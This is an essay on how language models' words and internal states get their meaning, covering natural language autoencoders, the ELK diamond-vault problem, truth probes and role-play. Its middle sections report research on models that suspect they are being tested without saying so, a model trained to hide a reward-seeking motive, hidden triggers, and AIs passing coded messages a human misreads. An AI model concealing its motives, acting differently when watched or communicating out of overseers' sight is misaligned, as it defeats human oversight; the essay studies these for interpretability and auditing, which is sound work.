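The cases with an ordinary prompt may have a simpler explanation. The answer describes Marion Starlight in old words, such as "monarchy" and "executed". If those words have inherited their meanings, the description picks out Robespierre. The prompt makes it clear that the new name refers to whoever fits the description. This explanation doesn't require the model to intend anything, but it relies on the user's request, so it wouldn't explain the answer to a random prompt.

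### Meaning from the pattern alone

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reject the premise that relations between expressions don't determine what the expressions mean. They hold that a word's meaning comes from its role in relation to other words and concepts. "Perpetual motion machine" is meaningful even though it refers to nothing. Since people use words according to these roles, a model can learn the roles from what people write.

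Logical words are the most promising examples. Perhaps someone means *and* by a word if she is disposed to infer "A and B" from A together with B, and to infer each of A and B from "A and B". Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that an electrical circuit can follow the same pattern, with an output that is on only when both inputs are on. The pattern amounts to *and* only if the things it joins are already true or false. Even then, the circuit can be read in two ways. It computes *and* if "on" stands for true, but *or* if "on" stands for false, because the output is then false only when both inputs are false.

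A large vocabulary has much less symmetry than this circuit. Anders Søgaard argues that the spaces of words in models have nearly the same shape as spaces of perception and of physical things. If so, text might fit only one arrangement of things in the world, just as the Spanish points have only one good fit with the English ones. But vec2vec starts with two sets of vectors and a measure of distance for both. To match words with the world this way, someone would first have to decide which things to include and what counts as the distance between snow and summer, and different decisions could give different matches.

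Millière and Buckner also mention that Ned Block, whose theory of conceptual role Piantadosi and Hill draw on, required concepts to connect what a system senses with what it does. A model that only reads and writes text has no obvious connections of this kind.

### Models that see and act

The premise that a model learns only how expressions relate to other expressions is no longer true of many current models. Developers train them on images as well as text. They also train some models by rewarding them when the code they write runs correctly or a robot they control completes a task.

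Searle would say that images reach the model as more symbols. Hattiangadi and Schoubye make a similar point when they say that a transformer handles only vectors, whether these come from words, proteins or the brain activity of a fish. They are right about the processing. But snow helps cause the white patches in a photograph of a snowy street, so the photograph is connected to snow in a way that doesn't depend on anyone's choice of words. If the model learns to match photographs with captions, though, the people who wrote the captions still decide which photographs count as pictures of snow.

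Training on images might also change how a model arranges words, but vec2vec provides little evidence about this. Jha and colleagues tested vec2vec with CLIP, a model trained partly on images, using only CLIP's vectors for text. Vec2vec matched the correct passage between 0% and 72% of the time, depending on the other model and the direction of translation. It did much better with models trained only on text. But CLIP also has a different underlying network and shorter vectors, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to the images.

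Acting on things can correct a model's mistakes without captions. If a robot takes a painted cardboard box for a block and puts something heavy on it, the box collapses. Further training can then teach the robot to treat boxes and blocks differently, even if nobody tells it which is which. This partly answers Fodor's worry that a machine couldn't be wrong about what counts as a block, but only for words about things the machine deals with. The robot has never dealt with Robespierre, for example. If it uses his name to refer to him, it does so because other people have used the name that way, as is also true of us.

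## Reading a model's internal states by putting them into English

A language model computes many activations before it writes a word, but an engineer who wants to know what one of them means sees only a list of numbers. In May 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), a paper from Anthropic, presented a method for turning such a list into a few lines of English. The method is named after the autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and then reproduce it from the compressed form, which in this method is an English description.

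### From numbers to English and back

The method uses three copies of one language model. One copy is the target, whose activations the researchers want to read, and they leave it unchanged. Another becomes the activation verbalizer, which writes a description of an activation. The last becomes the reconstructor, which reads the description and tries to produce the activation again. A round of training goes like this:

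1. The target reads a text, and the researchers record its activation at one word, usually about two-thirds of the way through the network.
2. They insert the activation into the verbalizer's prompt, in a place where the numbers for a word would normally go. The verbalizer writes a description of four or five short passages.
3. The reconstructor reads only the description and produces a list of numbers.
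4. A program measures how far this list is from the original activation. It adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the distance, and rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that led to a small one.

If h is the activation, V the verbalizer and R the reconstructor, the error is ‖h − R(V(h))‖², the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt activation. The researchers divide the average error by that of a system that always outputs the average activation, then subtract the result from 1, so a perfect reconstruction scores 1. If that system's average error is 0.5 and the autoencoder's is 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5, or 0.7.

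This error can fall even when the description isn't in English. In some early runs, the verbalizer drifted into garbled text while the reconstruction kept improving. The researchers therefore added a warm start, in which Claude Opus 4.5 read many snippets of text and wrote what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the target's activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. This alone gave scores of around 0.3 to 0.4. The main training also penalizes the verbalizer for moving far from the way it wrote after the warm start. The finished autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

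### How good the descriptions are

The researchers gave Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The description of its activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. To check whether this state affected the rhyme, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and changed related words too. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. When they added enough of it, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and about half the time it ended the line with "mouse" or "house".

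In another case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, and before anything in the message suggested it. The researchers therefore suspected bad training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

The descriptions also contain many invented details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims about a text's general theme were right more often than the names or quotations given. A claim was also more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words. The rate of false claims stayed roughly level throughout training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading the descriptions for themes and checking any conclusion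 by another method.

That is hard to do for their most striking use of the method, finding out whether a model suspects it is being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that in a test of whether Claude would do damage while writing code, descriptions showed signs of suspicion 16% of the time, although Claude never wrote that it suspected anything. The rate was 26% on a popular set of coding problems and under 1% in ordinary conversations. The rate also rose when the researchers pushed the target's activations towards suspicion, and tended to fall when they made the test prompts more realistic.

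In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) reply that a state registering artificial-looking prompts would rise and fall in the same way. This seems right. The results are good evidence that some state tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use, but they don't show that the state is a belief about being tested.

The researchers also tried the method on a version of Haiku 3.5 trained to do whatever it believed would get a high score from the reward model, a program that grades a model's answers during training, and to conceal this motive. According to Anthropic, an automated auditor discovered the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts when it could use the autoencoder but not the training data, and in less than 3% without the autoencoder. However, the verbalizer began as a copy of the model being audited, so some of what it wrote may have come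 from its own training rather than from the activation. This matters for interpreting the activation, though it may not matter for an audit that only needs a correct answer.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbalizer, because it is a whole language model, could infer things that the activation doesn't contain, and that they can't tell which part of an activation led to which claim. The method also takes a lot of computation, since it writes about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) for every activation.

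### More than the text already gives

A verbalizer might also infer the target's input text from an activation and then base its description on that text. The description would be correct, but anyone with the text could have written it.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two earlier methods. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a model while it processes a prompt, such as a question about the activation, and needs no special training. Latent Interpretation Tuning trains a model to answer questions about activations. Researchers usually test these methods with factual questions, such as one about the currency of a country mentioned in the target model's input text. Li and colleagues asked the same questions of a model that received the text but no activations.

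| Share of answers correct | Llama 3.1 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Interpretation Tuning | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| Text only | 64% | 68% |

So a good score on these tests doesn't show whether the method reads the target's state. In a further experiment, they used a verbalizer that had information that the target lacked, and it tended to answer from that information. They didn't test natural language autoencoders, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a model given the full text would probably do well on their own evaluations too.

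A better test keeps the text fixed and changes the model. Researchers have trained models to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that when three such models, each with a different word, were given the same text, a verbalizer trained for the original model gave three different answers. Since the text was the same each time, it can't explain the difference. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of the secret-word models and verbalized the result, which revealed the word for most of them. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes a similar check for a method that ranks candidate phrases by how well they fit an activation. The check is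 to substitute another activation and see whether the ranking changes.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to judge a blogger's age group, a book's period and an essay writer's native language. It nearly always did better when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. So its activations contained information that it didn't use when asked directly. But the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did better still from the text alone. Whether a description adds to the text therefore depends on who is reading the text.

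They also asked whether a misleading hint had caused the model's wrong answer, which can't be determined from the text. Neither longer training nor their improvements to the method helped much with this question. They suspect that an activation contains little information about what the model would have done without the hint.

### Cats and dogs

A good reconstruction doesn't show that a description is true, even if the description draws on the activation. Lewis objected that someone could know the Markerese translation of a sentence without knowing what the sentence means, and the same objection applies here. The reconstructor has to match descriptions to activations, and it can do this whatever the words mean to us.

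Suppose every text the target reads is about either one cat or one dog, and an autoencoder describes each correctly. We then build a second autoencoder from it. The new verbalizer writes what the old one would, but with "cat" and "dog" swapped, and the new reconstructor swaps them back before doing anything else.

| The target reads about | Old verbalizer writes | New verbalizer writes | New reconstructor treats this as |
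|---|---|---|---|
| A cat on a mat | "A cat is lying down" | "A dog is lying down" | "A cat is lying down" |
| A dog in a park | "A dog is running" | "A cat is running" | "A dog is running" |

Let S be the operation that exchanges the two words. The new verbalizer turns h into S(V(h)), and the new reconstructor turns a description z into R(S(z)). So for every activation, the new pair produces

R(S(S(V(h)))) = R(V(h)),

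because exchanging the words twice puts them back where they were. The two autoencoders rebuild exactly the same activations. If the old one scored 0.7, so does the new one, although all its descriptions are false.

The descriptions are false in English. One could also say that the two models share a language in which "dog" means cat, and that the descriptions are true in that language. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, connects this with Lewis's work on signalling, in which a signal means whatever the sender and receiver have settled on. But the engineer isn't a party to the models' convention. When she reads "A dog is lying down", she removes the quotation marks and concludes that the target is representing a dog. The reconstruction score doesn't justify that step.

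### What keeps "cat" meaning cat

Real autoencoders almost certainly don't swap the words "cat" and "dog". Both models start as copies of one trained on a great deal of English, so the reconstructor probably responds to "cat" much as the target does. The warm start pairs activations from texts about cats with summaries that mention cats. The penalty then discourages the verbalizer from writing "dog" where the warm-started version would have written "cat". A swap would also be hard to start, because the reconstruction would get worse if only one of the models changed.

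So the words get their English meanings from where the models started and what they read, and only indirectly from the match between activations. This works well for a topic such as cats, because Claude could see the text when it wrote the summaries. It works less well for a claim such as "The model is planning to mislead the user," because Claude could only guess what the target model was doing, and no later stage of training checks such a claim against the facts.

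The researchers looked for a private code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse. Denamganaï had another model rewrite the descriptions from a released autoencoder and also found little damage to the reconstructions. These tests would expose the simplest version of our exchange. If someone rewrote "dog" as "hound", the new reconstructor would have no rule for "hound" and would rebuild an activation about a dog. But if the two models had also swapped "hound" with "feline", "puppy" with "kitten", and all the French words for them, a paraphrase would make no difference.

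Changing the target's behaviour is a better test, because the target hasn't exchanged "cat" and "dog". Suppose it is reading about a cat, and the new verbalizer writes "dog". The engineer changes "dog" to "cat" in the description and pushes the target's activation in the direction of the change, expecting it to write about cats. But the new reconstructor converts her edit into a change from cat to dog, so the target writes about dogs, and she discovers that something is wrong. When the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in this way, the target did write about mice, which is good evidence that those words had their English meanings.

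### False claims in plain English

A description can also be false when its words have their normal meanings. Šekrst and Geld give the example of a state that occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately". A description of it mentions this pattern and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. Mentioning the pattern may be enough to rebuild the activation. If we replaced the claim about bad news with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as far as the new wording changed the rebuilt activation, whether or not the new claim was true.

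A defender could answer that training will favour true claims because they should help reconstruction more often than false ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some evidence for this when they deleted single claims from descriptions. Removing a true claim usually harmed reconstruction more than removing a false one. But removing a false claim on a related subject did more harm than removing an unrelated one, which suggests that being close to the truth matters a good deal. All these claims were about the text, so the experiment provides no evidence about claims like the one about bad news.

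Denamganaï tested how well a reconstructor can tell the correct description of an activation from rival descriptions. The test rebuilt an activation from each description and chose the description whose result was closest to the original activation. The correct description beat descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. In a harder test, the rivals differed from the correct description in a single claim, for example by saying "copyright" instead of "trademark". The correct description then won only 60.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The standard error was 6.7 points, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

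The second result may understate how well the reconstructor detects false details, because the test treated the verbalizer's own descriptions as true. If the verbalizer had made up "trademark", there was no reason to expect a more accurate reconstruction from it than from "copyright". The result also comes from only one autoencoder. But it shows that a reconstructor can be excellent at finding the right activation and poor at detecting a false detail.

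Bazzani and Mossing found that descriptions became less useful for judging a book's period as training went on, even while the reconstructions improved. Adding a final stage of training, in which another model checked the claims against the text and rewarded the true ones, made the descriptions much more accurate. When they used this reward throughout training, the verbalizer learned to write vaguely instead. The checker could only judge claims that the text confirmed or contradicted.

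For claims about what a state does, Šekrst and Geld propose the following procedure:

1. Separate the part of the description that identifies the state from the part that says what it does.
2. Change the second part and run both versions through the reconstructor.
3. If the rebuilt activation stays the same, mark the claim as unverified.
4. If it changes, push the target's activation in that direction and see whether the target does what the claim predicts.

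If the state really is a decision to soften bad news, for instance, weakening it should make the model blunter. This is a much better test than reconstruction, but it can leave several accounts of the state standing. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 read that even numbers would earn a reward, and then gave an even number when a user asked for an odd one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of its activation, pushed the activation accordingly, and got more odd numbers. They concluded that they had changed what the model believed about the reward. Šekrst and Geld think they may only have added something like an instruction. Both accounts predict more odd numbers, so choosing between them would take a situation in which a belief and an instruction had different effects. (The model's original behaviour was also fragile, and didn't seem to occur in the public version.)

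### Translating the machine or imitating the judge

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) described a similar difficulty before anyone built these autoencoders. Its report *Eliciting latent knowledge* is about how to train a system to tell us what another system knows. The standard example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what will happen there, while a human judge watches through a camera. We want to add a reporter, which reads the AI's internal states and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?"

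We could train the reporter on cases where the judge is confident of the answer. But two very different reporters would do equally well. A direct translator says what the AI represents. A human simulator works out what the judge would conclude and says that. They disagree only when the judge is wrong, for example when a thief has taken the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera:

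| What happens | What the AI represents | What the judge concludes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | Diamond present | Diamond present | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| The camera films a theft | Diamond gone | Diamond gone | "No" | "No" |
| A thief leaves a photograph | Diamond gone | Diamond present | "No" | "Yes" |

If all the training cases are like the first two rows, nothing favours the direct translator over the simulator. If they include a case like the third, labelled with the judge's answer, training favours the simulator. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* makes this point about any set of training answers that contains a mistake, because the only rule that fits all the answers is to say what the questioner thinks is true.

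The verbalizer's warm start has something in common with training a human simulator. Claude plays the judge, and the verbalizer learns to write what Claude would conclude about the target from reading the text. Later training instead rewards the verbalizer for being informative to the reconstructor. ARC's *ELK prize results* discusses a similar proposal, to reward a reporter when another AI can use its answers for some task. This should help in the vault example, because "The diamond is present" would be a poor description of a state that represents a theft, and the other AI would rebuild or predict the wrong thing. But two AIs that benefit from each other's messages could pass the information in a code, and a human who read the messages as English would still believe that the diamond was safe.

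There is a further possibility, in which the reporter neither lies nor imitates anyone. It could interpret the judge's words so that the judge's answers come out true of the AI's states. The argument goes like this:

1. The judge's answers are a set of sentences, such as "The diamond is in the vault", each about a particular occasion.
2. To count as translating, the reporter only needs some way of matching the words in these sentences with the AI's internal states on which the sentences are true.
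3. If the sentences are consistent and the AI has enough different states, many matchings will do this. (Logicians have a general result of this kind, Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any consistent set of sentences in standard logic is true on some interpretation.)
4. Training checks only whether the answers agree with the judge's. So it has no reason to prefer the matching on which "diamond" goes with the AI's representation of diamonds.

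For example, the reporter could match "The diamond is in the vault" with the state in which the AI represents that a diamond appears on the camera's screen. It would then answer "Yes" when the thief leaves the photograph behind. This answer is true on the reporter's interpretation, since a diamond appears on the screen, but it isn't what the judge was asking. Quine's proxy functions and the exchange of "cat" and "dog" worked in the same way.

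Asking more questions and preferring simple matchings would eliminate most of the strange ones, such as one that paired "diamond" with the AI's representation of eggs. The matching about the screen is harder to rule out because it is simple and, if the judge relies on the camera, fits the judge's answers better than the correct matching does. We would have to look at something besides the answers. One suggestion is to trace how each state developed during training and what it does in the network, much as the history of a name helps to settle whom it refers to.

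*ELK Thought Dump* compares the trainers with the philosophers' radical interpreter. The trainers can record every activation in the network, which gives them a big advantage over Davidson's interpreter, who can't see inside Maria's head. But when Maria says "Sta nevicando", the interpreter can look out of the window to see whether it's snowing. The trainers often can't look in the vault, and they need the reporter most when they can't.

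### States without an English word

The reporter may also have to translate states that don't correspond to anything the judge can ask about. In 1763, nobody knew that "jade" covered two minerals, now called jadeite and nephrite. Suppose an AI had distinguished them, and a thief had replaced a lump of jadeite with nephrite. Even a direct translator would have had to answer "Yes" to the question "Is the jade still there?", and its owners could not have asked which mineral was there.

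A verbalizer that has to use English has the same limit, and it may not detect when the limit applies. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention the related worry that some states may be impossible to put into words at all. For example, a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour may be unable to describe the trigger even when other methods can detect it.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *Position*, conclude that we need new words for machine concepts that people should learn and for human concepts that machines should learn. They say a good new word is general enough to use in many contexts and specific enough to have a precise meaning. To demonstrate, they taught a model one new word that controls the length of its answers and another that makes its answers more varied. Both worked, but people already understood length and variety, so the demonstration shows that a model can learn words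 for human concepts, which is the easier half of the proposal.

The harder half also shows that translating a state doesn't always make it understandable. Suppose researchers find a state with no English equivalent and call it "blicket". The verbalizer can now write "blicket" whenever the state occurs, and the reconstructor can use the word to rebuild the activation. An engineer who reads "blicket" learns no more than a reader of our coded dictionary learned from K2. To understand the word, she has to find out when the state occurs and what it leads the model to do, just as Harman would have to study physics to understand "quantum number". Davidson's argument against wholly untranslatable languages allows for gaps like this.

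Some evidence suggests that people can learn a concept this way. In 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues reported a study of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They looked for patterns in its activations that affected its choice of moves but seemed to be missing from human games, and picked out positions that illustrated each one. Four grandmasters tried to solve some of these positions, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then tried new positions based on the same patterns. All four did better on the new positions, although nobody had defined the patterns for them in words.

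Four players is a very small group, and some of the improvement may have come from practice. Chess also makes this kind of teaching unusually easy, because AlphaZero's moves show what it would do in any position, and a player can try them on a board. It would be much harder to collect clear examples of a state that affects how a language model treats its users. Even in chess, the grandmasters may have learned a different idea that leads to the same moves in the positions they saw. To find out, researchers would need to look for positions where the two ideas lead to different moves.

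## Reading a model's internal states by what would make them true

A verbalizer pairs an activation with a description in English. An engineer could instead ask what would have to be true for the model's state to be correct, as Davidson's interpreter does with Maria's sentence. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, sets out a programme for doing this, in which researchers identify a system's propositional attitudes, such as its beliefs and goals, and not just its active concepts. If a model's states for "kill" and "humans" are both active, it might be representing that it should kill humans or that it shouldn't. Researchers also need to know the system's attitude to the proposition, because a system that represents an earthquake may believe that one has happened or may be trying to cause one.

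Chalmers sees this as a new version of radical interpretation. Davidson's interpreter starts from behaviour, and Lewis's starts from the physical facts about Karl. Chalmers's interpreter starts from the computational facts about a system and the relevant facts about its surroundings, and has to work out the system's attitudes from them. For a neural network, the computational facts include its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history. Engineers can get nearly all of these facts about a language model.

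The aim is what Chalmers calls thought logging, a running record of a system's attitudes. Adapting his example, part of the log for a chess program might be:

- **Goal:** I win this game.
- **Judgement (80% confident):** I will win if I move my queen to f8.
- **Goal:** I move my queen to f8.

A complete log of a system's attitudes might never end, because a system that believes it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or snowing, that it is raining or today is Tuesday, and so on. Chalmers therefore suggests logging only the attitudes active at a given moment, or searching for those that meet some criterion.

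### Information and use

To solve for attitudes, an interpreter needs a theory of what gives a state its content. Chalmers finds two principles in most such theories. The information principle is that a state represents what it correlates with under the right conditions, such as those in which the system evolved or was trained. For example, some neurons in the visual system represent edges at a certain angle because they fire when one is present. The use principle is that a state's content depends on what the state leads the system to do. Roughly, a system wants what its actions would bring about if its beliefs were true.

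Neither principle seems to be enough. Information works well for perception, but less well for concepts like addition or democracy. It can also suggest content that isn't there. Researchers found an activation pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet that occurs when the model flatters people. But someone can flatter people without having the concept of flattery, so the pattern may not represent flattery.

How a state is used is a better guide to its meaning for abstract concepts, but it often leaves several interpretations open. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues found which layers of a language model mattered most when it completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Researchers can make such a model write "Rome" instead by changing one of these layers. The altered model also writes that people who want to see the tower should fly to Rome, as if it had a new belief. Yet it doesn't complete "Rome has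 a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower".

### How a probe assigns a truth condition

Most work on belief in models relies on probes, which apply the information principle. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a particular fact off a network's activations. To train a probe to detect whether there is a black disc on square e4 of a game board, researchers record the network's activation in thousands of positions and label each one by whether the disc is there. A program then looks for a list of weights that separates the two groups.

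Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, define a simple probe of this kind. If h is the activation, μ the average activation in training and w the list of weights, the probability that the fact holds is

p = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The dot means that we multiply each number in one list by the number in the same position in the other, then add the results. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If h − μ is (2, −1) and w is (1.5, 0.5), the sum is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, and the probability is about 0.92.

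If the probe is accurate on new positions, the researchers may go on to claim:

- An activation for which w · (h − μ) is positive is correct, as far as e4 is concerned, if and only if there is a black disc on e4.

This is the counterpart of a T-sentence. It mentions an activation on the left and uses the words "a black disc on e4" on the right. It also goes beyond the correlational evidence, because it implies the network would be mistaken if the state occurred when e4 was empty. To justify that, the researchers need some reason to think the network treats the state as being about e4.

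### The Othello board

In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues reported probing a network trained on Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. The network was trained on lists of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3", without the rules or a picture of the board, and learned to predict mostly legal moves. Goldstein and Levinstein report in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that the probes classified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. The network did equally well on games that began with an opening move left out of its training, so it wasn't just repeating games.

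A probe could have done this even if the network kept no record of the board, because the activations might have stored only the list of moves and the probe might have learned enough about Othello in training to compute the position from it. The researchers therefore changed the activations so that the probe read a different disc on a square, but left the list of moves unchanged. The network then predicted moves that fit the altered board, even when no legal game could produce that board. So the state carries information about the board and the network uses it, which is good evidence for the truth condition.

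The results still depend on how researchers label the squares. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, point out that probes give very different results if discs are labelled as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. A black disc's label then depends on whose turn it is. A researcher who considered only colour might have missed what the network was tracking.

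A thought log would also need to cover propositions that nobody had trained a probe for. Chalmers describes a step towards this that Jiahai Feng and colleagues took in 2024. One of their probes finds the names in a text, another finds the countries, and a third finds which name goes with which country. From a text about Greg and Italy, the probes can produce LivesIn(Greg, Italy). With 20 names and 20 countries, they can cover 400 propositions without 400 probes, much as our seven axioms covered every sentence in a fragment of Italian. But someone still has to choose in advance which kinds of word and which relation to probe for.

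### Probes for truth

Another kind of probe is meant to work for any sentence. Researchers give a model true and false sentences, record its activation at the end of each one, and train a probe to separate the two groups. They call the probe's list of weights a truth direction. If a new sentence scores high, they conclude that the model takes it to be true.

This method involves charity. Researchers label "The city of Paris is in France" as true because they believe it, and they assume the model has got it right too. Once the probe works on easy sentences, they can use it on sentences the model might be wrong about.

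Poulis and colleagues tested how far such probes generalise, mainly in a Llama model with 32 layers. From the fourth layer on, probes trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" classified new sentences of the same kind almost perfectly. But from the fourth to the tenth layer, they misclassified nearly every negated sentence, scoring "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as false and "The city of Paris is not in France" as true. A probe would do this if it ignored the word "not" and responded only to whether the city and the country belonged together. The problem disappeared in the middle layers.

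Other sentences required the model to count or calculate, such as one about how many of five cities were in Germany, or a sum with three operations. For these, probes could detect truth only in later layers, and they generalised much less well. Asking the model to judge whether each sentence was correct also changed the truth direction, and could improve generalisation on the simpler factual sentences. The probes may still have measured truth despite their weak results on sums, since a model that can't do a sum may not represent the stated answer as either true or false.

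### Foster's objection again

Foster showed that an "if and only if" can be true without giving the meaning, and the probe that ignored "not" is a case of this. In its training sentences, the city and the country belonged together if and only if the sentence was true. Friedman and Duede mention other labels that would fit much the same data, including "reasonable" and "widely believed by experts". We can see how the readings come apart by changing the sentences:

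| Sentence | True? | City and country belong together? | Widely believed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Paris is in Japan." | No | No | No |
| "Paris is not in Japan." | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Bats are blind." | No | Does not apply | Yes |
| "(38 + 17) − 6 = 49." | Yes | Does not apply | Hardly anyone has considered it |

A probe trained only on sentences like the first two could be measuring any of these things. Adding negated sentences rules out the reading about cities and countries, and adding popular mistakes counts against the reading "widely believed". Foster's altered theory was harder to rule out, because adding "and 17 is a prime number" to a truth condition made no difference to whether it was met in any circumstances.

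The reading "believed by experts" is nearly as hard to rule out. Researchers take their labels from what experts believe, so they can't label a sentence true if every expert thinks it false. If the experts are wrong about something, the labels will be wrong too, as they were for the judge who saw a photograph of the diamond. Sums that nobody has worked out before are useful here because a computer can label them without relying on anyone's opinion, but probes do worst on these sentences.

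### Four standards for belief

Even a state that tracked truth perfectly might not be a belief, since a thermometer tracks the temperature without believing anything. In 2024, Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four standards for deciding whether a state of a language model counts as a belief. The table follows Friedman and Duede's summary. For each standard, its last column adds a reading that the standard counts against.

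| Standard | What it requires | Reading it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right where we would expect the system to be right | "Many people say this", on subjects where many people are wrong |
| Coherence | The system's states fit together, so that it doesn't take both a sentence and its negation to be true | "The city and the country belong together", and "these words often occur together" |
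| Uniformity | The same kind of state occurs across different subjects | "This is correct geography" |
| Use | The state helps to produce the system's output | "The probe can work this out", where the model itself makes no use of the information |

The early layers of the Llama model fail the coherence test, and so does the model that directs tourists to Rome but can't name the tower there. The difficulty with sums and counting is evidence against uniformity. The Othello network does well on use, but only for one game.

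None of the standards rules out a state that tracks expert opinion, which is mostly accurate, fairly coherent, covers many subjects, and would be very useful to a model that answers questions. They don't rule out acceptance either. A barrister may accept that her client is innocent for the length of a trial, and argue on that basis, without believing it. Friedman and Duede explain that beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, whereas acceptance varies with what is at stake. They doubt that probes alone can tell the two apart. To find out what the barrister believes, we would want to see how she behaves outside the courtroom.

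### What behaviour adds

Goldstein and Levinstein think that language models meet the main conditions philosophers have set for representing the world. They are less sure that models have beliefs and desires, because these also involve dispositions to act. Interpretivists such as Davidson and Daniel Dennett hold that a system has beliefs and desires if they best explain sufficiently complex behaviour, whatever is going on inside it. Representationalists such as Fodor also require an internal state with the right content and the right role.

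An interpretivist can point to programs that write software. They divide a task into parts, write a plan, run tests, and revise the plan when something fails. A natural explanation is that the program wants the code to work and believes that a certain line is causing the error. Goldstein and Levinstein list some complications. The user supplies the goal, the program usually starts each session without memory of earlier ones, and small changes to a prompt can change what it does. They regard this instability as perhaps the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires, but leave the question open.

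They expect a representationalist to settle the question more easily, since we have complete access to what happens inside a model. Friedman and Duede reply that researchers need to study behaviour to know what to look for. They give an example from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in their own electric fields. Scientists had studied the fish by applying signals to the whole body. After watching the fish hunt, they realised that such signals mostly came from other fish, and that prey affected only a small area of the body. When they applied signals to smaller areas, they discovered a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

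Cappelen and Dever (2025) go further in *Going Whole Hog*, arguing that finding a state with methods like probing is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to have the corresponding mental state. To show that it isn't necessary, they imagine a speaker whose brain contains a module with the rules of grammar. She normally uses shortcuts to build sentences from remembered ones, and the module only occasionally checks the results and corrects the shortcuts. They think she is following the rules even when the module is idle, but someone who examined her brain as she talked would find only the shortcuts. Other people could even do the checking, in which case the rules wouldn't be in her head at all.

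To show that it isn't sufficient, they consider a network that identifies animals. Researchers find the image that most excites one of its units, look at it, and conclude that the unit detects dogs' snouts. But the researchers supplied the word "snout" themselves. If neurons forming the shape of Argentina fired whenever you thought of Aristotle, that wouldn't show that you were thinking of Argentina.

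The example of the speaker is convincing for rules of grammar or logic, which can shape what someone does without appearing as separate steps. It is a weaker objection to the Othello study, which claims only that the network has certain states and uses them. The complaint about snouts is fair when the label comes from looking at a picture, but the Othello researchers took their labels from actual board positions and checked them by changing the network's moves. Cappelen and Dever allow that a reliable causal connection with snouts might give the unit its content, and that such findings could support conclusions about thought alongside further philosophical argument.

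### Charity towards an actor

Suppose a model playing Aristotle writes that the sun goes around the earth. In another conversation, the same model writes that the earth goes around the sun. If we take both statements at face value, we have to conclude that the model contradicts itself on a simple question. Under the principle of charity, we should avoid that conclusion if we can.

Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two ways to resolve the apparent contradiction. Each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs, so that no single agent holds contradictory ones. Or there might be one agent with a stable aim, such as pleasing the user, which doesn't always write what it believes. Lewis's version of charity favours the second explanation, because the model was trained on a great deal of modern astronomy, and if we had that evidence and were asked to play Aristotle, we would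 be pretending.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) looked for a difference of this kind inside models. They paired each of 15 characters, including Darwin, with false statements that people of the character's time would have accepted, such as that the aether transmits light waves. They then measured whether taking on a character changed the scores that a truth probe gave these statements. On their scale, 0 is the average score of ordinary false statements and 1 is the average score of true ones. They also had the model assert a false claim, then challenged it and asked questions whose answers depended on the claim.

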